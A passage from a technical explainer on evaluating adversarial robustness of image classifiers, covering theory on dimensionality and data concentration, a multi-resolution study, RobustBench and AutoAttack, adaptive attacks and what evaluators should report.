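The result also depends on U, and real images aren't spread evenly over the space of possible images. Almost all of that space looks like static, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar. Suppose a class fills a region as large as the CIFAR-10 image space would be if every value were restricted to half its range. The region's volume is 1/2^3,072, so U is about 10^925, and the formula gives a positive probability only for L_2 budgets above about 26, nearly half the longest possible distance between two images.

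Shafahi and colleagues argue that the distribution of the data is the main cause of vulnerability, and don't claim that a large number of dimensions is enough to cause it. They use MNIST digits enlarged by copying pixels as an example in which dimensionality and vulnerability have no fundamental link. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues doubt that the data cause the vulnerability at all. They would expect higher resolution to help a good classifier, because neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution rises.

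### How much of the space a class takes up

If robustness is impossible when data are spread evenly, it might be possible when they are concentrated. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) proved that robustness requires concentration. If some classifier is robust at an L_2 budget of epsilon, then nearly all of at least one class must lie in a tiny part of the region that the classifier assigns to that class.

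A robust image must be at least epsilon from the edge of the region that the classifier assigns to its class. In d dimensions, shrinking a ball of radius 1 by epsilon on every side leaves (1 - epsilon)^d of its volume, and other shapes inside the ball lose at least as large a share. If CIFAR-10 images are rescaled to fit inside such a ball, the usual epsilon of 0.5 becomes about 0.009. Since 0.991^3,072 is about 10^-12, the robust images must fit into roughly a trillionth of the region.

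Concentration alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could be concentrated in the same place. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to be mostly more than 2 x epsilon apart, which guarantees that one exists. This follows from applying the half-distance argument for choosing a budget to whole distributions instead of a sample of images. The proof doesn't provide a practical way to train such a classifier.

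Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the first condition on three sets of photographs. For each class, they drew the smallest box around its images, with the sides aligned to the directions in which the images vary most, and expressed its volume as exp(-lambda x d). A larger lambda means that the class is more concentrated. These are the averages over the classes:

| Dataset | 32 pixels a side | 64 | 96 |
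|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed (15 kinds of vegetable seed) | 0.80 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Food-30 (30 dishes) | 0.82 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| ResynthDB (pictures from ten image generators) | 1.28 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

At 32 pixels a side, the average box for a kind of seed has a volume of about 10^-1067. At that volume, the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives no useful bound for perturbations near the usual size.

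The increase with resolution is less certain. A box needs more images than dimensions, or it is flat in some directions and has no volume. VegSeed has only 300 photographs per class, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made about 100 altered copies of each. This gave about 30,000 images, barely more than the 27,648 dimensions of a 96-pixel image. With so few images, the box may be far too thin in many directions, and the error is likely to be worst at 96 pixels.

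They also had no practical way to check the second condition, that the classes are far enough apart. The theory therefore leaves open whether a robust classifier exists for these photographs.

### Errors in random noise

A third approach starts from mistakes that the model makes without an attacker. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, add random Gaussian noise to an image, with a standard deviation of sigma for each value, and count how often the model gets the noisy image wrong. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, the error rate determines the L_2 distance to the nearest error. For an error rate of 1%:

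distance to nearest error = 2.33 x sigma

The number 2.33 comes from the normal distribution, which exceeds its mean by more than 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time. The noise itself has an L_2 norm of about sigma x √d, because every value contributes to it. With a sigma of 0.1:

| d | L_2 norm of the noise | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 3,072 | 5.54 | 0.23 |
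| 150,528 | 38.8 | 0.23 |

A model that classifies 99% of noisy CIFAR-10 images correctly can therefore have an error more than 20 times closer to the original image than the noisy images are. Most of the noise moves the image parallel to the decision boundary, while an attacker moves it straight towards the boundary. The ratio of the two distances grows with √d for the same reason as in the single neuron.

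Ford and colleagues found that most images in their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests were close to the predicted relationship, even though real boundaries aren't flat. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model differed most, with errors further away than predicted. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the formula predicted that the nearest "miniature poodle" error would be at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. An attack allowed to choose any wrong label found a different error at 0.024, so the distance for one class can badly overstate the model's robustness.

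A similar limit holds for noisy images, for any model. If 1% of the noisy versions of an image cause errors, at least half of the noisy versions are within 2.33 x sigma of an error. To move errors further from noisy images, a developer has to reduce the error rate under noise.

Evaluators can test a defence on corrupted images, which takes little compute and doesn't need gradients. Ford and colleagues report that performance on these images can distinguish real defences from those that only make gradients vanish. If a defence greatly improves accuracy under PGD but makes no difference to accuracy in Gaussian noise, the evaluator should suspect that the PGD attack was too weak.

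### Photographs at four resolutions

Enlarging an image adds dimensions but no detail. To increase both, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues took larger photographs from the same three datasets and shrank them to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. At each size, they trained four kinds of network with four treatments: no defence, adversarial training, JPEG compression and a denoising program. This produced 64 networks per dataset, or 192 in all.

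They ran PGD with a limit so large that it had no effect, and stopped when the label changed. For each network, they recorded the mean squared error (the average squared change per value) that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. Two other measures follow from this figure:

typical change in brightness levels = 255 x √(mean squared error)

L_2 norm = √(d x mean squared error)

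The table shows the most robust network at each size.

| Dataset | Measure | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | Mean squared error (x 10^-5) | 66.7 | 10.0 | 7.36 | 4.32 |
| VegSeed | Typical change, in levels | 6.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| VegSeed | L_2 norm | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | Mean squared error (x 10^-5) | 31.6 | 14.9 | 8.65 | 5.68 |
| Food-30 | Typical change, in levels | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
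| Food-30 | L_2 norm | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | Mean squared error (x 10^-5) | 7.11 | 3.75 | 0.648 | 0.308 |
| ResynthDB | Typical change, in levels | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| ResynthDB | L_2 norm | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to make as the number of dimensions grows. That is true if we measure the change per input value, but not if we measure the L_2 norm. On VegSeed, the mean squared error at 400 pixels per side is about a fifteenth of that at 64, so the typical change per value is about a quarter as large, but the L_2 norm is about 60% higher. An evaluator who used the same L_2 budget at every resolution would conclude that the 400-pixel network was the most robust of the four.

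The L_2 norm dips at 128 pixels because the most robust VegSeed model was an EfficientNet at 64 pixels and a ResNet50 at the larger sizes. Among adversarially trained ResNet50s, the L_2 norm rises with each increase in image size, from 1.7 to 4.6.

The L_2 norm doesn't always rise, however. Attacking an undefended ResNet50 on ResynthDB required a perturbation with an L_2 norm of 0.29 at 64 pixels but only 0.16 at 400, so the model became easier to attack by either measure.

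These figures also allow a rough test of the √d prediction. If vulnerability grew in proportion to √d, the typical change would be 6.25 times smaller at 400 pixels than at 64, and the L_2 norm would stay the same. For the most robust networks, the typical change was only 2.4 to 4.8 times smaller. Their vulnerability therefore grew more slowly than the √d rate predicted for untrained networks, which fits the finding that adversarial training weakens the effect.

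The training method may explain part of the trend. During adversarial training, the attack took at most 200 steps of 0.01 at every resolution. If each step had an L_2 length of 0.01, as is common for this attack, the training perturbations couldn't exceed an L_2 norm of 2. That allows a typical change per value of 4.6 levels at 64 pixels but only 0.7 at 400, so the high-resolution networks would have had much weaker adversarial training. This doesn't explain why the undefended networks also became more vulnerable.

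Targeted attacks showed a similar pattern. Averaged over the possible target classes, forcing a particular wrong label took an L_2 norm about 1.5 to 2 times as large as an untargeted attack. On VegSeed, this ratio fell from about 2.0 at 64 pixels to 1.5 at 400, but on ResynthDB it was slightly higher at 400 than at 64. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prove that this ratio approaches 1 as d grows, but their proof requires the same evenly spread classes as the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues.

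The study doesn't separate the effects of geometry, data and network design, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave the cause open.

### Comparing models that take different image sizes

To test whether switching from 64-pixel to 256-pixel images would make a classifier less robust, an evaluator should use the same photographs at both sizes and keep the change per value constant, since no rule limits the total L_2 norm of the perturbation when an attacker uploads a picture. An L_2 budget of 1 at 64 pixels then becomes 4 at 256. The budget for adversarial training needs the same conversion. Reporting the L_2 norm alongside the typical change per value lets readers check whether the conclusion depends on the measure.

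The number of dimensions should be that of the image the attacker can change, which may differ in size from the image the network processes. One of the four networks in the resolution study, based on the image model CLIP, resizes every image to 224 x 224 pixels. When the original image is 400 x 400 pixels, the attacker controls 480,000 values, but the network processes only 150,528 after resizing. Using the smaller number in the conversion would make the attacker's L_2 budget too small.

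The 64-pixel classifier is also worth testing on 256-pixel images that are attacked and then shrunk. If it is more robust than a classifier trained on the larger images, the developer could keep the smaller network and still ask users for large files. The ImageNet experiment of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggests that an adversarially trained network will often do better with the full-resolution images.

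Clean accuracy can also affect how robustness compares across image sizes. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that networks for larger images were usually more accurate without an attack, so they could have higher robust accuracy at very small budgets and lower at larger ones. The developer needs the full curve of robust accuracy plotted against the change per value for each image size. If the system also runs a detector, the evaluator should test the two together, because AutoAttack's perturbations were easier to detect at higher resolution in the Fourier experiments on ImageNet.

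## Using a standard benchmark

Evaluators who make all these choices independently will rarely get comparable figures. RobustBench reduces this problem by fixing the dataset, norm, budget and attack in advance.

### What RobustBench fixes

RobustBench has four L_p settings. The counts are from July 2026, when Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared its models with undefended ones.

| Dataset | Norm and budget | Defended models |
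|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L_infinity 8/255 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10 | L_2 0.5 | 20 |
| CIFAR-100 | L_infinity 8/255 | 38 |
| ImageNet | L_infinity 4/255 | 30 |

In all four leaderboards, the attacker knows the whole model and tries to cause any wrong label. There is no leaderboard for MNIST, for L_0 or L_1 budgets, or for data other than images. Croce and colleagues run the attack themselves instead of relying on the developers' figures, and they publish many of the models so that others can repeat the test.

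The settings vary slightly between entries. Carlini's *Initial Query* uses a copy of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard from about early 2024 as a test question for a language model, and seven older entries in that copy have a budget of 0.031 (about 7.9/255). The ImageNet scores come from 5,000 images, so scores near 60% have a margin of error of about 1.4 points.

### Defences that RobustBench excludes

Croce and colleagues accept only defences for which a standard attack is likely to give a reliable result. This rules out three designs:

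| Excluded design | Why a standard attack is unreliable | What the developer should do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Zero gradients, for example from rounding the input | PGD has no direction to follow, and attacks without gradients are usually weaker | use an approximate gradient that suits the defence |
| Randomised predictions | the gradient and the predicted label can differ between runs | average the gradient over many runs |
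| An optimisation loop at prediction time | computing a gradient through the loop is difficult or very expensive | design a loss for that particular defence |

Defense-GAN is an example of the last design. Before it classifies an image, it searches for the closest image that its generator can produce.

Randomness also changes what robust accuracy means. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of classifying an attacked image correctly on each independent run. An attacker who can submit the image ten times has a 65% chance of causing at least one error, so the developer has to state how many attempts the attacker gets.

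Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these rules bias the leaderboard towards designs that are easy to test. They excluded some defences to keep the scores reliable, and they plan to relax the rules if someone finds a dependable standard test for the excluded designs.

A developer can also offer a certificate. RobustBench says that defences outside its rules often just make gradient-based attacks harder, but it makes an exception for defences with provable guarantees. A certificate can help pin down a network's true robust accuracy. One small network on the leaderboard has a certified accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy is between the two. However, its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

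### AutoAttack's four components

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that the evaluator doesn't have to tune anything. It runs four attacks in this order:

- APGD with cross-entropy, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, for 100 steps.
- APGD with a different loss, called the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which aims for nine wrong classes in turn with 100 steps for each.
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack, which also aims for nine wrong classes with 100 steps for each.
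- Square Attack, a black-box attack that changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

Nine wrong classes are all there are on CIFAR-10, but less than 1% of those on ImageNet.

APGD starts with a step size of twice the budget, which is large enough to cross the L_infinity ball. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far. It does the same if the best loss hasn't improved since the last check and the step size wasn't changed at that check.

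The DLR loss solves the problem of gradients that round to zero when a model's scores are far apart. In its untargeted form, it is:

DLR loss = -(correct class's score - highest wrong score) / (highest score - third-highest score)

If the correct class scores 10 and the next two score 6 and 2, the loss is -(10 - 6)/(10 - 2) = -0.5. Multiplying every score by 1,000 doesn't change this loss, but would make the cross-entropy gradient vanish.

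Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, so an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The software's instructions, by Croce and colleagues, include a small example with 50 CIFAR-10 images and just the two APGD attacks:

| Stage | Images still correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46 | 92% |
| After APGD with cross-entropy | 27 | 54% |
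| After APGD with the DLR loss | 26 | 52% |

An ordinary PGD attack on the same images gave 58%.

The attacks can differ much more than this. Croce and Hein tested one CIFAR-10 model with their L_1 version of AutoAttack. Its accuracy was 32.2% and 33.4% under the two APGD attacks, 78.6% under FAB and 20.2% under Square Attack. The model classified 16.9% of the images correctly under all four attacks. Square Attack, a black-box attack, reduced accuracy more than any of the white-box attacks did, which is the hardness inversion that Gilmer and colleagues describe. An evaluator who had used only FAB would have greatly overestimated the model's robustness.

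### Retesting published defences

The 2020 retest used AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It found lower robust accuracy than published for all but two of the models, and the drop was more than 10% for 13 of them. A version of AutoAttack that uses slightly more compute found lower accuracy for all but one.

Croce and Hein also compared APGD with ordinary PGD on 43 models trained for L_infinity. The first row shows results for PGD with momentum and a step size of a quarter of the budget, the version that most often produced the lowest accuracy.

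| Attack | Average robust accuracy, cross-entropy | Average robust accuracy, DLR loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best standard PGD | 54.84% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 48.53% |

Changing the loss lowered the average by about 4 to 5 points, while the automatic step size lowered it by only 1 to 2. So an evaluator who can improve only one thing about a PGD test should try another loss.

Four defences on a late-2020 version of the leaderboard in RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* failed almost completely, with robust accuracy below 2% despite clean accuracy of at least 89%. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model fell only slightly, from the 45.8% they had measured under PGD to 44.0% under AutoAttack.

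### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack is one the evaluator designs for a particular defence. They work out which part of the defence makes standard attacks fail, then replace or bypass that part while searching for adversarial inputs. For example, they might attack a version of the network without that part, then test the resulting inputs on the complete system.

AutoAttack can't adapt in this way, and none of the four attacks it runs may be able to handle something in a given defence. Developers also know the test in advance, so they can keep adjusting a defence until it scores better against AutoAttack without making the model harder to attack by other means. *Reliable Evaluation* recommends AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and doesn't claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

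RobustBench therefore gives the best known robust accuracy next to the AutoAttack figure. AutoAttack also raises a flag when its result may be unreliable, and Croce and colleagues then run further attacks. These three CIFAR-10 entries are from the early-2024 copy:

| Defence | AutoAttack | Best known | Attack that lowered the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | adversarial examples made for the network it was built on |
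| MixedNUTS | 70.08% | 69.71% | an adaptive version of AutoAttack, run by its developers |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% | more random starts, including 30 for Square Attack |

Stable Neural ODE would have ranked first by AutoAttack alone, just ahead of a model with 71.07% robust accuracy. But the network it was built on had a best known robust accuracy of 66.56%, so there is no evidence that adding Stable Neural ODE helped. AutoAttack flagged Stable Neural ODE and k-Winners-Take-All, but not MixedNUTS.

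Something similar seems to have happened with MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network after training. According to Bunzel, it has the highest AutoAttack score in all four settings. The project's own model list gives lower figures, which put it slightly behind unmodified networks of the same design:

| Setting | MeanSparse, AutoAttack | MeanSparse, model list | Unmodified network, model list |
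|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L_infinity | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, L_2 | 87.28% | 84.33% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, L_infinity | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, L_infinity | 62.12% | 58.92% | 59.56% |

The list includes no explanation for the difference. It shows Stable Neural ODE at 64.20%, the best known figure, so a stronger attack probably lowered the MeanSparse scores too. If so, MeanSparse's apparent gain of 1.6 to 2.6 points came from making AutoAttack less effective.

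*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a more extreme failure of a standard attack. Classifiers with a small network added in front had accuracies of about 80% to 90% under ordinary PGD, but other attacks could break them completely.

Adaptive attacks have their own drawbacks as a basis for a benchmark, since they take time and their strength depends on who designs them. An earlier site, RobustML, relied on outsiders to submit such tests, but Croce and colleagues say too few did. Even the lowest robust accuracy found by any known attack is only an upper bound on the true value.

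### The highest scores from 2017 to 2024

The table shows how the leading scores rose in each setting. The scores are the best known robust accuracy, and most figures come from the project's model list.

| Setting | Date of leading model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L_infinity 8/255 | 2017 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| | 2019 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| | October 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
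| | 2023 | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| | 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10, L_2 0.5 | 2019 | 90.8% | 69.2% |
| | October 2020 | 94.7% | 80.5% |
| | 2023 | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-100, L_infinity 8/255 | 2019 | 59.2% | 28.4% |
| | October 2020 | 69.2% | 36.9% |
| | 2023 | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet, L_infinity 4/255 | 2019 | 62.6% | 29.2% |
| | 2020 | 68.5% | 38.1% |
| | December 2023 | 78.6% | 59.7% |

The last row for each setting is the latest leader. In July 2026, Bunzel found no models from after 2024 on the leaderboard, and the last code change listed on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, was in March 2025, so a newer paper may report a higher score that nobody has submitted. RobustBench has no L_1 leaderboard, but in 2021 Croce and Hein reached 60.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L_1 budget of 12, with a model whose clean accuracy was 87.1%.

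Lists copied from the leaderboard can be incomplete. The project's own model list leaves out models that aren't available to download, so it has 75 defended CIFAR-10 models for L_infinity, compared with the 98 that Bunzel counted. Anyone claiming a record should also check the current leaderboard and recent papers.

The leaderboard also doesn't show how much a defence lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel compared each model with an undefended network of the same or a similar design and found that the defended models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 for L_infinity, 3.5 for L_2, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is the most dependable because all 30 comparisons used the same design, compared with only 10 of 38 on CIFAR-100.

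### Extra data and larger networks

Part of the progress comes from more training data and larger networks. Four CIFAR-10 models from one October 2020 paper help separate the effects of the two. The first number in each network's name is the number of layers, and the second is the width.

| Network | Extra images in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | yes | 89.5% | 62.8% |
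| WideResNet-70-16 | yes | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| WideResNet-34-20 | no | 85.6% | 56.8% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | no | 85.3% | 57.1% |

Extra images raised the largest network's robust accuracy by 8.7 points. Increasing the network's size added 3.1 points with extra images but only 0.3 without them, although the second comparison starts from a larger network. Under L_2, extra images raised the largest network's robust accuracy by 6.0 points.

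Later models used artificial images instead. One 2021 paper trained three networks with 100 million of them. Robust accuracy was 58.5% for a small ResNet-18, 63.4% for a WideResNet-28-10 and 66.1% for a WideResNet-70-16. Even the ResNet-18 did better than the WideResNet-70-16 trained without extra images in 2020, though the training methods also differed.

The leaderboard's "extra data" column doesn't count artificial images. A model trained on 50 million of them, a thousand times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, is still listed as using no extra data. A developer comparing training methods needs to read the note under each entry and compare models that share the same training data and network.

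### Whether the ranking holds in other settings

The ranking of training methods on CIFAR-10 is fairly stable between L_infinity and L_2. Methods from papers published in 2023, March 2021 and October 2020 rank in the same order under both norms. But a separate model was trained for each norm, so this doesn't mean that a single model would do well under both.

Rankings can change sharply under a norm the models weren't trained for. The CIFAR-10 leader of 2019 had 59.5% accuracy under L_infinity but 8.3% in Croce and Hein's L_1 test. The multi-norm model of Maini and colleagues does worse under L_infinity but had 46.5% accuracy in the same L_1 test.

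The best network designs also differ between datasets. WideResNets lead on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while the ImageNet leader is a Swin-L, a transformer that divides the image into patches. A 2023 method for designing robust convolutional networks ranks fourth on the project's CIFAR-10 leaderboard but 17th on its ImageNet one, although it used different networks on the two datasets. The ImageNet leaderboard is therefore the better starting point for choosing a model for photographs.

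### Comparing implementations of attacks

An evaluator who doesn't use RobustBench has to choose attack software, and that choice can matter as much as the choice of attack. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) summarise AttackBench, their benchmark of gradient-based attacks, which covers 102 attacks and nine networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

AttackBench gives every attack the same number of queries, counting both forward passes, which compute the scores, and backward passes, which compute the gradient. Otherwise, an attack with 100 steps and five random starts would get five times as much computation as one with 100 steps and a single start. AttackBench also keeps the best adversarial example found during the search, whereas many libraries return only the last.

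For each network, Cinà and colleagues combine the results of all the attacks into the lowest possible robustness curve. They then measure the area between this curve and the curve from a single attack. A smaller area gives a higher "optimality" score, up to 100% for an attack that matches the combined curve everywhere. An attack's final score is its average over the networks. An attack that scores 100% can still be imperfect, because all the attacks could have missed the same adversarial examples.

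The four attacks that did consistently well were sigma-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD. APGD needed more computation than PDPGD, especially on ImageNet. Most surprisingly, results differed between versions of the same attack. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in the AdvLib library but 26% in ART.

Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the loss function and the number of random starts. They also found code that crashed or handled class labels incorrectly. An evaluator should therefore run the chosen software on a public model with a known score before testing a new defence. If AutoAttack gives 59.5% robust accuracy for that model and the evaluator's attack gives 75%, the attack is probably weak or faulty.

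### Averaging over attacks in DEEPSEC

DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark, tested many combinations of attacks and defences. Croce and colleagues cite three problems that Carlini found with it.

DEEPSEC averaged a defence's results over several attacks. If a model keeps 90%, 80% and 10% accuracy under three attacks, the average is 60%, but an attacker who can use all three can reduce accuracy to 10% or less. Adding weak attacks would raise the average without making the model safer.

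DEEPSEC also tested defences under threat models they weren't trained for. This can be useful if the evaluator reports each result separately, as with the L_1 tests above. Combining the results into an overall ranking penalises a defence for failing to do something its developers never claimed it could do. RobustBench tests submitted models under the threat models they were trained for.

The third problem was excessively large perturbations. An L_infinity budget of 0.5, for example, lets an attacker turn any image grey. Budgets this large can expose a weak attack, but they are no use for ranking defences.

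### What to report

A reader needs the following information to interpret or repeat a test:

1. The dataset, the number of test images and how the evaluator chose them, with any corrections to the labels.
2. The form of the input that the attacker changes, its valid range, and any resizing or other processing that follows.
3. The norm and budget, with units. For L_0, whether the budget counts pixels or values.
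4. The attacker's goal and knowledge, including whether they know about any detector.
5. Each attack's software version, loss, number of steps, random starts and queries.
6. Clean accuracy, and robust accuracy counted image by image over all the attacks.
7. The clean accuracy of the same network without the defence.
8. The largest perturbation in the saved adversarial examples. AutoAttack prints this figure, which should be about 0.03137 for a budget of 8/255.
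9. The adaptive attacks that the evaluator tried, including those that failed.
10. Robust accuracy at other budgets, ideally as a curve.
11. The size of the network and all extra training data, real or artificial.
12. The margin of error.

### Reading one leaderboard entry

The early-2024 copy in Carlini has this entry in second place for CIFAR-10 under L_infinity 8/255:

| Column | Entry | Meaning |
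|---|---|---|
| Method | *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* | the paper that describes the model |
| Note | 50 million synthetic images | the artificial images added to the training data |
| Standard accuracy | 93.25% | the model classifies 9,325 of 10,000 unperturbed images correctly |
| AutoAttack robust accuracy | 70.69% | 7,069 images survive all four attacks |
| Best known robust accuracy | 70.69% | no other recorded attack has lowered the score |
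| AutoAttack evaluation potentially unreliable | no | AutoAttack raised no flag |
| Extra data | no | no extra real images |
| Architecture | WideResNet-70-16 | a large convolutional network |
| Venue | ICML 2023 | the conference where the paper appeared |

AutoAttack broke 2,256 of the 9,325 images that the model had classified correctly, so its success rate was 24.2%.

The entry assumes an attacker who knows the whole model, starts from a given test image and can set exact pixel values. The norm and budget let the attacker change every value by up to 8 brightness levels, which *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* considers unrealistically large. The entry doesn't report robustness at any other budget. It also assumes that the original labels are correct and remain valid after the attack, which isn't true of every CIFAR-10 image.

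The model in first place had a robust accuracy of 71.07%, a lead of 38 images. With 10,000 test images, each score has a margin of error of about 0.9 points. Because both models were tested on the same images, an image-by-image comparison could be more precise, but the leaderboard gives only totals.
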